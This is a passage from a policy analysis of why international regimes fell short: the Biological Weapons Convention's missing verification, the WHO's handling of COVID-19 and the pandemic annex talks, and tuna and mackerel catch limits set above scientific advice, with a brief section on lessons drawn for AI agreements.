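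Inspection worked better in Iraq. UN inspectors arrived after the 1991 war with powers that no ordinary treaty grants, and they still needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. They succeeded largely by tracing imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, in quantities far beyond what Iraqi hospitals could use. Inspectors with enough time and wide access can thus find a hidden programme through purchases and records, even if every building has a plausible civilian use.

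Inspections of American laboratories might also have reassured Moscow. Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed that the Americans were continuing their programme in secret. But the Soviet military had other reasons to want the weapons.

### The verification protocol of 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq persuaded members to try to add inspections to the treaty. A group of experts first studied which measures were technically possible, and in 1995 a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, began to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001.

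The text would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and asked about doubtful declarations. It would also have investigated suspected violations if a member requested it and the organisation's executive council agreed.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said redrafting could not fix it. Ambassador Donald Mahley, quoted by Wasil and colleagues, said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that visits would expose companies' trade secrets and US biodefence work, and that the protocol would weaken export controls.

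Mahley's objection was the most technical and had some merit. A government could hide its weapons work in a building too small or too ordinary to need declaring, and inspectors on random visits would never go there. Supporters replied that the protocol also allowed investigations of undeclared sites, and that anything that made cheating riskier was better than nothing.

The objection about trade secrets was partly technical too. A drug company's production strain can be very valuable, and a small sample might give it away. The main American drug industry association accepted investigations based on specific evidence but opposed random visits. American drug makers had already experienced inspection when Russian teams visited Pfizer sites in return for the Western visits to Russia. To meet such concerns, the draft let the host of a random visit largely decide what the visitors could see. This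 made the visits less intrusive but less likely to detect a violation. Each concession to the industry therefore strengthened Mahley's argument.

The dispute over exports was political. Developing countries wanted easier access to biological equipment, and Western governments wanted to keep refusing sales that looked dangerous. Secrecy about biodefence was also a matter of policy. In September 2001, American newspapers revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts and planned to make a more potent anthrax strain. Officials described the work as defensive, but declaring it would have invited awkward questions.

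The drug industry's influence does not amount to capture by the tests used here. Its proposals weakened the protocol, but the American government had its own reasons to reject it. In the same year, the administration also rejected the Kyoto Protocol and moved to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. It might well have rejected the weapons protocol even if every drug company had supported it.

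The American refusal ended the negotiations for everyone because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus. Several delegations wanted to continue. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings for non-governmental groups, argues in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (CBW Events, 2025) that without the consensus rule they could have done so. The resulting protocol might still have been worth having, but it would have left out the American biotechnology industry, the world's largest, and with it many of the plants most in need of checking.

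### A secretariat of four

The treaty had no permanent staff for its first three decades. In 2006 members created the Implementation Support Unit with three officials, and in 2022 they agreed to add a fourth. *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*, an information booklet hosted by a Thai university, puts the treaty's annual budget at just over $2.1 million. During the protocol talks, one outside estimate put the cost of a full inspection organisation at about $30 million a year. Members do not always pay even the smaller sum. In 2017 unpaid dues threatened to close the unit and cancel meetings, according to Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017).

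In 2022 members also set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification back on the agenda for the first time in two decades. The group was due to finish in December 2025 but did not. The annual meeting that followed was scheduled for three days but closed on the first without agreeing on a programme or rules of procedure, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Russian objections to how observers take part had already reduced earlier annual meetings to formalities.

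By the end of the working group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of its draft report. They had five working days left, scheduled for 7–11 December, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

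No part of the text is final until members accept the whole, so the percentage is less reassuring than it looks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Delegates also remained divided over export controls, which had contributed to the protocol's failure. Even if they agree on everything, the draft would set up bodies on science and on technical assistance, and another working group to discuss verification, but it would not create inspectors.

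### The chemical ban and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has almost everything that the biological ban lacks.

| | Biological ban | Chemical ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500, including inspectors |
| Declarations | Politically expected, unchecked | Legally required, checked by inspectors |
| Inspection of a suspect site | Security Council must order it, and a veto can stop it | Any member can demand it, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it |

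The chemical weapons ban has achieved far more disarmament than the BWC. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the watch of OPCW inspectors. Some of the difference comes from the weapons. A useful chemical arsenal runs to hundreds or thousands of tonnes and needs particular ingredients, while a state can grow a biological one from a small culture within weeks. The chemical industry also supported its treaty and helped to test the inspections. The same inspectors would therefore probably achieve less under the BWC.

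Inspectors did not prevent violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention either. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria. Inspectors did not begin to get access to sites that Bashar al-Assad's government had concealed until after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

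Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as Novichok, a type of nerve agent Russia had never declared, and the OPCW confirmed the identification. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In 2024 the United States also determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

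No member of the chemical weapons treaty is known to have ever demanded a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, although the treaty makes one almost impossible to refuse. Governments may fear facing a demand in return, or being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The treaty has solved much of the problem of checking what states declare and some of the problem of establishing who used a weapon, but not the problem of punishing a government that is a great power or is protected by one.

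### What writers on AI have taken from it

Wasil and colleagues compare five security arrangements and conclude that verification is probably a necessary foundation for any AI agreement. They treat the nuclear and chemical inspectorates as models and the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. They expect governments to accept intrusive checks only in proportion to the danger they perceive, and cite 2001 as a case where American worry about proprietary information outweighed the case for such checks.

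Their own account of Syria shows that the lesson applies only to detection. In 1990 the British and American governments had a defector's testimony about Biopreparat and chose to keep it secret. An inspector's report would have been harder to keep secret, which may be the best argument for inspectors in a case like this.

The case also roughly fits the view of skeptics such as Dodge and Hochberg, who expect a dictatorship to cheat while a democracy complies, as happened after 1972. But the United States had already decided that it could do without biological weapons, so Soviet cheating harmed it less than it would have harmed a country that had given up something it valued.

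The timing of verification also matters. The members of the BWC agreed on the ban first and left verification for later, and half a century on they are still debating whether to hold talks on it. The nuclear regime was able to strengthen its inspections after Iraq deceived it, but it could build on an existing agency, trained inspectors and a legal right of entry.

### Why there were no inspectors

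The immediate reason the Biological Weapons Convention failed was that it gave members no independent way to check whether others were complying, and left investigations to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty was designed this way largely because biological weapons are easy to hide among legitimate work, and because a Soviet government that intended to keep its programme would probably not have signed a treaty with real inspections. Stronger rules in 1972 might have kept the Soviet Union out of the treaty, but other governments would then at least not have mistaken its signature for compliance.

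Weak enforcement played a smaller part. It helps explain why other governments relied on quiet diplomacy after 1989, but it explains less about the years before, when they had suspicions but little proof. The consensus rule has mattered more since 2001, because it has let the United States, and later Russia and Iran, hold up changes that most members supported.

States widely accept the ban, so its problem has not been a lack of legitimacy. Nine states have joined the convention since 2017, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping these weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. That may be right, but the weapons are also unreliable and hard to aim, so many states would probably have done without them anyway.

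## What went wrong at the WHO in the COVID-19 pandemic?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, deals with natural outbreaks. It had thousands of staff when COVID-19 appeared, compared with the four officials who look after the Biological Weapons Convention, and its members had accepted binding rules on reporting outbreaks. But the WHO could not enter a country uninvited either, and when it issued its highest level of alert in January 2020, most governments did little for another month.

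### What the Health Regulations require

The rules are the International Health Regulations, which members rewrote in 2005 after an epidemic of SARS, another coronavirus disease. They took effect in 2007 and cover 196 countries. A national government that learns of an urgent outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. If the outbreak could be an international emergency, the government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. An outbreak qualifies if it meets at least two of four conditions: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well cross borders, and it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

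The WHO can also follow up on reports in news stories, scientists' messages and other unofficial sources. It then asks the government concerned, which must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours, to verify them. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other members when the danger justifies it. It can send experts only with the government's permission.

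The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from a committee of experts and from the affected country. The declaration does not oblige other members to do anything. The Regulations forbid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and require a member that goes well beyond the WHO's advice to explain why, but they contain no penalties.

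### From the first patients to the word "pandemic"

The main official account of the first weeks is *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The WHO's members had asked for the review, and the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, picked the two chairs, a former prime minister of New Zealand and a former president of Liberia. One of the 13 panellists was Zhong Nanshan, a doctor who had advised the Chinese government on the outbreak. The Panel said it did not intend to assign blame.

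In the second half of December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, China, admitted several patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, and the next morning a Chinese business publication reported one of them. The WHO learned of the outbreak that day from a disease-alert website that had translated the article, an email from Taiwan's health authorities, and a public bulletin that its China office noticed, rather than from a report by the Chinese government.

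The WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received a briefing on 44 cases on 3 January. It alerted every member state two days later. A laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January. WHO experts first reached Wuhan on 20 January, almost three weeks after the agency heard of the outbreak.

During those weeks the WHO warned that the virus might spread between people, but on 14 January it also tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of this. On 20 January Zhong confirmed on Chinese television that the virus was spreading between people and that health workers had caught it. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January.

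The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an emergency. Tedros flew to Beijing, the committee met again, and he declared one on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had reported a total of 98 cases. The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January.

The committee recommended no travel restrictions. A day later the United States announced it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and 38 countries had told the WHO by 27 February that they were restricting travel. Far fewer began serious testing and contact tracing, and the Panel calls February a "lost month". Many governments acted only after 11 March, when the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic. The term had no legal meaning in the Regulations, and 114 countries already had cases.

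If Tedros had declared the emergency a week earlier, it might have made little difference, because most governments ignored the declaration for several weeks. The Panel suggests that governments underestimated the threat, and that waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the danger was uncertain.

The Regulations also require members to build up laboratories, surveillance and other defences, and to grade themselves every year. The average grade was 64 out of 100. Neither these grades nor two outside assessments, one of which ranked the United States first in the world, predicted which countries would cope well.

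### What is still in dispute

It is unclear whether China's first report was late. If the two time limits are counted from the Wuhan notices of 30 December, together they expired on 2 January, a day before China briefed the WHO. But if the national government learned of the outbreak only on 31 December, the briefing was just in time.

China's later silence is harder to defend, because the Regulations also require a government to keep sending accurate details, including laboratory results. The Panel found that by the end of December there were signs that the virus was probably spreading between people, about three weeks before China confirmed it. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported on recordings of internal WHO meetings from January, in which officials complained that China was giving them data only minutes before it appeared on state television. How much Beijing knew and how much local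 officials kept from it remains uncertain.

Taiwan, which China has kept out of the WHO, says it hinted at human-to-human transmission in its email of 31 December by mentioning that patients were in isolation. The WHO says Taiwan only asked for information in the email.

The origin of the virus also remains unproven. The Panel treated an animal origin as settled and thought bats were the most likely source. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group leaned towards an animal origin too, but said China had not shared the data needed to rule out a laboratory accident.

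### The bolder WHO of 2003

The WHO had behaved quite differently during the SARS epidemic, although it had fewer formal powers.

| | SARS, 2002–03 | COVID-19, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases that states had to report | Cholera, plague and yellow fever | Anything that might be an international emergency |
| Time from first known cases to the WHO's learning of them | About three months | A few weeks |
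| WHO advice on travel | Postpone non-essential trips to affected areas | No restrictions |
| Director-General's public tone towards China | Critical of the delay | Full of praise |
| Spread before symptoms | None known | Common |

In March 2003 the Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued a global alert about SARS, though no rule provided for one. The WHO then advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing and Toronto, despite Canada's protests. In April China admitted undercounting its cases and dismissed its health minister. The epidemic was over by July, after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

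The Independent Panel argues that the 2005 Regulations made the WHO slower, because they require the Director-General to meet certain conditions before acting. Under these rules, the Director-General can issue formal travel advice only after an emergency committee has met. But the rules did not require Tedros to praise China, and they let him share information over a government's objections. Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, may have been more willing to offend a member state. China was also much less powerful in 2003.

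The virus itself probably explains more of the difference in outcome. People with SARS became infectious only some days after they fell ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them in time. The same alert and travel advice would have achieved less against COVID-19. The comparison shows that the WHO could act boldly without formal powers, but not that doing so would have stopped the pandemic.

### Why governments report late

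A government that reports an outbreak may immediately lose trade and visitors, while other countries get most of the benefit. According to the Panel, health officials from the local level up see only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak. In November 2021, for example, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant within days of identifying it, and the United States, the European Union and others promptly restricted travel from southern Africa.

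*Navigating Hurdles* (Sheerah, Alzaaqi et al., 2024) lists weak enforcement among the reasons the International Health Regulations failed. It is part of the explanation, since governments faced no penalty for hiding information or for closing their borders against advice. But other members could punish a government for hiding an outbreak only after discovering it, and there is little evidence that penalties improve treaties outside trade and finance. Compensating countries that report early would weaken the motive for hiding an outbreak, and would not depend on other members discovering what a government had hidden.

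Another problem with the travel rule is that governments may well have been right to break it. In the Panel's review of 28 countries, those that acted early and aggressively did best, and several of them, including New Zealand, closed their borders. If border closures do help, members will ignore advice against them in the next pandemic too, and a country with an outbreak will again have a reason not to report it.

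### Consent, money and China

The WHO's dependence on its members' consent was a design failure. The WHO did not get agreement to visit Wuhan until 15 January, and its experts could then see only what their hosts allowed. Members had chosen this arrangement. The Panel counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since 2009 that had recommended better pandemic preparations, and found that governments had not carried out most of their proposals.

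The WHO's funding was another weakness in its design. Before the pandemic, fixed membership fees covered less than a fifth of its budget. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, which donors usually earmarked for their own purposes. The Panel considered this a serious risk to the agency's independence and wanted fees to cover two-thirds of the core budget. But its report does not show that lack of money delayed the alarm.

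Money is also a poor explanation for the WHO's alleged deference to China. In 2018–19 the United States gave the agency about $893 million and China about $86 million, so an agency that followed its donors would have sided with Washington. A more likely explanation is that the WHO needed China's permission to send a mission and its cooperation to get data, and the WHO's leaders thought praise would secure both. On this view, the deference came from the same rule on consent. The WHO's private complaints and public praise are consistent with either capture or this explanation, so showing capture would require evidence that the agency suppressed something it knew, or dropped a decision, because China asked it to.

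The praise still damaged the WHO's legitimacy, especially in the United States. President Trump accused it of covering up for China and gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020. His successor, Joe Biden, cancelled the notice when he took office.

### Who got the vaccines

The distribution of vaccines also failed, though states broke no rule, because the Regulations do not oblige them to share vaccines. By spring 2021 several rich countries had secured enough doses to vaccinate their populations twice over, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a first dose. The WHO and its partners had set up a purchasing pool, COVAX, which aimed to buy two billion doses by the end of 2021. By mid-March it had shipped only 30 million, partly because its funding arrived after rich countries had signed their own contracts. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022.

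Governments answer to their own voters and were bound to put them first in a shortage. The companies kept control of their technology. The WHO created a pool for sharing patents and know-how in May 2020, but a year later the pool had received no contributions. Sheerah and colleagues note that many rich countries that spoke of solidarity spent two years opposing a proposal by India and South Africa to suspend vaccine patents. Drug companies lobbied against the proposal too, but Tedros supported it, so their lobbying does not make the WHO a captured body.

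### What members have repaired

Members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help members carry out the rules. The Panel had wanted the WHO to have short-notice access to outbreak sites and authority to publish information without a government's approval. Members gave the WHO neither power and added no penalties.

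They also negotiated a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It covers prevention, research, health systems and the supply of vaccines, and will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it. Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* that negotiators removed the word "compliance" and settled for "monitoring implementation". For now, the treaty requires only periodic reports from members. Deol and colleagues want independent reviews, because governments can easily manipulate their own reports.

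Opponents feared that the treaty would let the WHO order lockdowns or override national laws. The final text rules this out explicitly.

### The missing annex

Negotiators could adopt the pandemic agreement in 2025 only by postponing its hardest part, an annex on how countries and manufacturers would share pathogens and medical products. Under the agreement, countries will quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers will give the WHO quick access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of it free. The agreement cannot open for signature without the annex. Members missed their May 2026 deadline for completing it and extended the deadline by a year.

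The main dispute is over whether every company that uses the shared material must sign a binding contract on what it will give back. Developing countries want these contracts. The European Union opposes them, and its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls this a "transactional approach", according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Indonesia replied that it is normal to want to know what each side has committed to. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries also want users to be able to download sequences anonymously. Anonymous downloads would make it impossible to tell which companies owed anything.

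The African countries have gone further and proposed that each country or region keep control of its pathogens and data. A manufacturer would have to sign one agreement with the country or region for access and another with the WHO on benefits (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). After the experience with COVID-19 vaccines, they understandably do not want to rely on goodwill. But open access to data had advantages in 2020. A fund for epidemic vaccines was backing some of the first candidates by 20 January, nine days after the virus's sequence became public, and having to sign two contracts first could have delayed that work.

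Members have solved a similar problem before. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO around the start of 2007, because companies were using such samples to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011 members agreed on a scheme for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts with the WHO that set aside part of their future production. The scheme shows that governments and companies can accept binding contracts, although no influenza pandemic has tested whether the companies would deliver. It was easier to agree on because it mainly covers physical samples. Companies can now design a vaccine from a genetic sequence alone, so a country that withholds samples has less to bargain with once the sequence is public.

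The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. Delegates reported "significant progress", including on how to share benefits under a legally binding system, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March. As of December 2026, negotiators aim to finish the annex in time for the assembly in May 2027. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" was still unsettled after the September round.

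The WHO's constitution allows the assembly to adopt such a text by a two-thirds vote, so the deadlock does not come from a consensus rule. But outvoting the European Union would achieve little if the countries that produce the vaccines then refused to join.

### The American withdrawal

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump again ordered the United States to leave the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19, its lack of independence from members' political influence, and the size of American payments. Rebel News, a right-wing Canadian outlet that opposes the treaty, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that the United States says its exit took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States has also rejected the amended Regulations. Argentina announced its own withdrawal in February 2025.

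The Soviet Union and its allies also left the WHO around 1949, and they began to return in the mid-1950s. But the United States was the largest donor, and it withdrew without paying about $260 million in fees. The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in November 2025 it expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts by mid-2026. Some of these cuts would have happened anyway, because other governments were also reducing aid.

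The remaining members agreed in 2025 to raise their fees by 20%, so the WHO will probably survive, as most organisations do after a powerful member leaves. The higher fees make it somewhat less dependent on earmarked gifts, as the Panel wanted. But with a quarter fewer staff, it will probably be slower to check reports of outbreaks.

The withdrawal also affects the talks on the annex, because several of the largest vaccine makers are American and a treaty the United States has not joined cannot oblige it to make them share anything. A contract between the WHO and a company would bind the company wherever it was based, which gives developing countries another reason to insist on contracts. The US government could still block exports in an emergency, even if its companies had signed such contracts.

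## Why did fisheries and whaling bodies not hold their members to limits?

Members of fisheries bodies argue every year over how to share fish, much as the WHO's members are still arguing over how to share vaccines in a future pandemic. Scientists tell the fisheries members roughly how much they can catch without running down a stock, and they often allow more. In whaling, governments were eventually stricter than their scientists, and the majority permitted no commercial hunting even after the scientists devised a cautious formula that would have allowed some.

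### From a stock assessment to a national quota

A regional fisheries management organisation is a group of governments that manages fish which cross borders or live on the high seas, beyond any country's waters. Five of these bodies manage tuna, and the best known of them is the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT).

Every few years, scientists put reported catches, surveys and other data into a model that estimates how many adult fish a stock has and how heavily fleets are fishing it. They compare the results with reference points such as the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely. They then recommend a catch that would meet the governments' objective, for example an even chance that the stock will be above its danger level in two years. The governments meet, set a total allowable catch and divide it into national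 quotas.

The total can rise above the scientific advice at several points. Sometimes the advice itself leaves room for a high total. In 1998, scientists recommended a limit of 1,500 to 2,500 tonnes for western Atlantic bluefin tuna, and ICCAT chose 2,500 (Galland, Nickson and colleagues, 2018, *On the importance of clarity in scientific advice for fisheries management*).

Bargaining over shares also makes limits harder to set and keep. Governments base their claims partly on past catches, so a country that overfishes now may be able to claim more later. Many of these bodies try to decide by consensus. The Log's *U.S. Wins Historic Bluefin Tuna Quota Increase at ICCAT Meeting* reports that ICCAT's 2025 bluefin deal needed the consent of all 55 members. If one member holds out for a bigger share, raising the total is easier than cutting another member's share. A holdout can also block a decision.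 In November 2026 the United States blocked a long-term plan for blue sharks because the EU would not extend it to mako sharks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Meeresschutz im Atlantik*.

Fishing companies often have people on the national delegations. The United States has three ICCAT commissioners, and US law requires one to have experience of commercial fishing and another of recreational fishing. This lets the industry make its case within the delegation, though it does not necessarily control the delegation's position.

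Finally, a member that dislikes a limit can often opt out of it by filing an objection. In 1995 the fisheries body for the north-west Atlantic gave the EU a quota of about 3,400 tonnes of Greenland halibut, out of a total of 27,000. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas, and Canada and the EU negotiated a new division.

Objections also weakened the limits on yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean. In 2019 members agreed to cut catches by about 10%, although their scientists had advised 25%, according to the campaign group Blue Marine Foundation's *Catching frenzy on yellowfin tuna to continue* (2019). Several countries later exempted themselves from the limits by objecting. According to a fishing industry group quoted in Baird Maritime's *Europeche*, members agreed in May 2026 to limit the total catch to 436,867 tonnes in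 each of the next two years, compared with current catches of 489,742 tonnes, and brought the main objectors back under the limits.

### How often governments follow the advice

Galland and colleagues went through the whole history of advice and decisions at two tuna bodies.

| | ICCAT, since 1970 | Western and Central Pacific, since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| Acted, but not fully in line with it | 20.6% | 23.4% |
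| Took no action | 40.4% | 59.6% |

Most of the team worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for lower catches, but they were lenient when the advice was vague, counting any decision that fitted a reasonable reading of it as following the advice. However, they did not measure how far governments missed the advice, so a limit 1% too high counts the same as one double the advised level.

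*Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) scored 18 organisations on their rules and on the state of their stocks. They averaged 57% for their rules and 49% for their stocks, and two-thirds of the stocks were depleted or overfished. Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) describes a newer study that put 100 questions about management to 16 organisations. The average score was 45.5 out of 100, and on average more than half of an organisation's target stocks were overexploited or had collapsed.

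Neither study can show how these stocks would have fared without the organisations. Some were declining before anyone managed them. The western Pacific body followed its scientists' advice least often in Galland and colleagues' count, yet its scientists now estimate that its four main tuna stocks are in good condition. One reason is that a group of island states controls much of the best fishing ground and sells a limited number of fishing days there. Another is that new growth data in 2017 led scientists to judge the bigeye tuna stock much healthier than they had thought.

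### Bluefin tuna: from 61,000 tonnes to 11,000

Bluefin tuna from the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean can sell for very high prices in Japan. From the 1990s, fleets caught them in nets and towed them live to cages, where farms fattened them for export. Nobody could easily count or weigh the fish in the cages, and fleets caught far more than they reported.

| Year | Scientists' advice (tonnes) | ICCAT's limit | Catch |
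|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 26,000 or less | 32,000 | About 50,000 (estimate) |
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 | About 61,000 (estimate) |
| 2009 | 8,500–15,000 | 22,000 | About 20,000 (reported) |
| 2010 | 8,500–15,000 | 13,500 | About 11,000 (reported) |
| 2017 | About 23,000, reached gradually | 23,155 | About 24,000 (reported) |
| 2020 | 36,000 | 36,000 | About 35,000 (reported) |
| 2023–25, per year | 40,570 | 40,570 | |
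| 2026–28, per year | 48,403 | 48,403 | |

In 2007, ICCAT set its limit at about twice what scientists advised, and the fleets caught about twice that limit. The next year, independent reviewers appointed by ICCAT wrote that its management of the fishery was "widely regarded as an international disgrace".

ICCAT had already begun to tighten its controls. It shortened the season for the large net boats, raised the minimum size of fish and put observers on vessels. It also required each batch of tuna to have papers tracking it from the boat to the buyer. Because Japan bought most of the catch, it could hurt a cheating fleet by refusing fish without papers, wherever the fleet landed its catch.

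ICCAT made its deepest cut to the bluefin limit after a threat from outside. In October 2009 Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. A month later ICCAT reduced the limit for 2010 from the planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. Parties to CITES rejected the ban in March 2010, by 68 votes to 20, but ICCAT still cut the limit again that November, to 12,900 tonnes. The timing suggests that the threat helped, though by then members were also embarrassed by the reviewers' report and afraid of losing the fishery.

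The stock recovered faster than most people expected, partly because of several good years for young fish. ICCAT then raised the limit quickly. Its scientists had advised a gradual increase "in steps over e.g. 2 or 3 years", and members took this to mean they could reach the full amount within three years. One of the scientists in charge told Galland and colleagues that he had meant each step to last two or three years. In 2017 the scientists recommended a steep rise, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tuna Managers Must Favor Precaution Over Politics to Protect Atlantic Bluefin's Recovery* (2017) called it risky. The fishery has not collapsed since, so Pew's warning looks too pessimistic so far.

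In 2022 ICCAT adopted a harvest rule, which sets in advance how the catch limit will respond to the data. Scientists tested candidate formulas on many simulated stocks, and members chose one with at least a 60% chance of keeping the real stock healthy. Every three years scientists put abundance indices into the formula, and the limit rises or falls with them, though it cannot rise by more than 20%. The formula produced the limit of 48,403 tonnes that applies from 2026, reported in Baird Maritime's *Norway increases Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing quota for 2026*, and that limit runs until 2028.

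The rule came more than a decade after the cuts, so it cannot explain the recovery. It may make a relapse less likely, because members agreed to it before they knew what limit it would give them. They still bargain over shares, but so far the total has been growing, so one member can get more fish without another getting less. Members will find the rule harder to follow when the formula calls for a cut.

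### Mackerel: agreeing on the total but not the shares

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim mostly through national waters, so the countries along their route negotiate catch limits among themselves. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises them on how much to catch. In the early 2000s, the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands usually agreed on a total close to that advice. For 2002, ICES advised 694,000 tonnes and they agreed on 683,000, although actual catches were higher.

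Around 2007, mackerel began to spread north-west. Iceland caught 4,222 tonnes in 2006 and 112,286 in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025). Icelanders argued that fish feeding in their waters were partly theirs, while the established countries did not want to give up quota to a newcomer. The Faroe Islands then demanded a larger share, and their catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Since then, each party has declared its own quota, and the combined quotas have exceeded the advised catch.

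| Year | ICES advice, upper end (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 |
| 2014 | 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | About 755,000 (forecast) |

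A 2014 deal between the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands narrowed the gap for a while but left Iceland out. It lapsed after 2020, when the United Kingdom had left the EU and become a separate party. Norway's catch then rose from 211,672 tonnes in 2020 to 294,086 in 2022. ICES calculates that catches have exceeded its advice by 39% on average since 2010.

The countries accepted ICES's scientific advice on the total catch and repeatedly promised to follow it, but each claimed too large a share. If a country with a tenth of the fishery takes 10,000 tonnes too much, it gets all of that fish now but bears only about a tenth of the future loss.

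By 2025 the stock had fallen so low that it might not produce enough young, and ICES cut its recommended catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* shows that in December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes instead.

The higher figure also came from ICES, whose standard formula gives it for a stock of this size. The Faroese government defended it on those grounds. PelAC (2026), an EU advisory council on which the industry sits, traces the difference to one assumption. Reviewers of the draft advice had asked for forecasts based on the number of young fish in 2017–2024, instead of the better years from 2014. ICES estimated a 39% chance that the stock would still be below the danger level in 2027 even with no fishing. The chance was 50% with a catch of 174,357 tonnes and 57% with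 299,010, so the four governments took a somewhat greater risk by choosing the higher figure.

They agreed on shares for themselves that added up to 79.45% of the total. The EU industry complained that this rewarded countries for inflating their quotas in earlier years and left too little for the EU (Baird Maritime, *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*). According to the European Commission (2026), the quotas of all the coastal states added up to about 108% of the 299,010 tonnes. Russia, which fishes mackerel mainly on the high seas, set itself another 67,548 tonnes. On these figures, the quotas for 2026 total about 390,000 tonnes, more than twice the headline advice.

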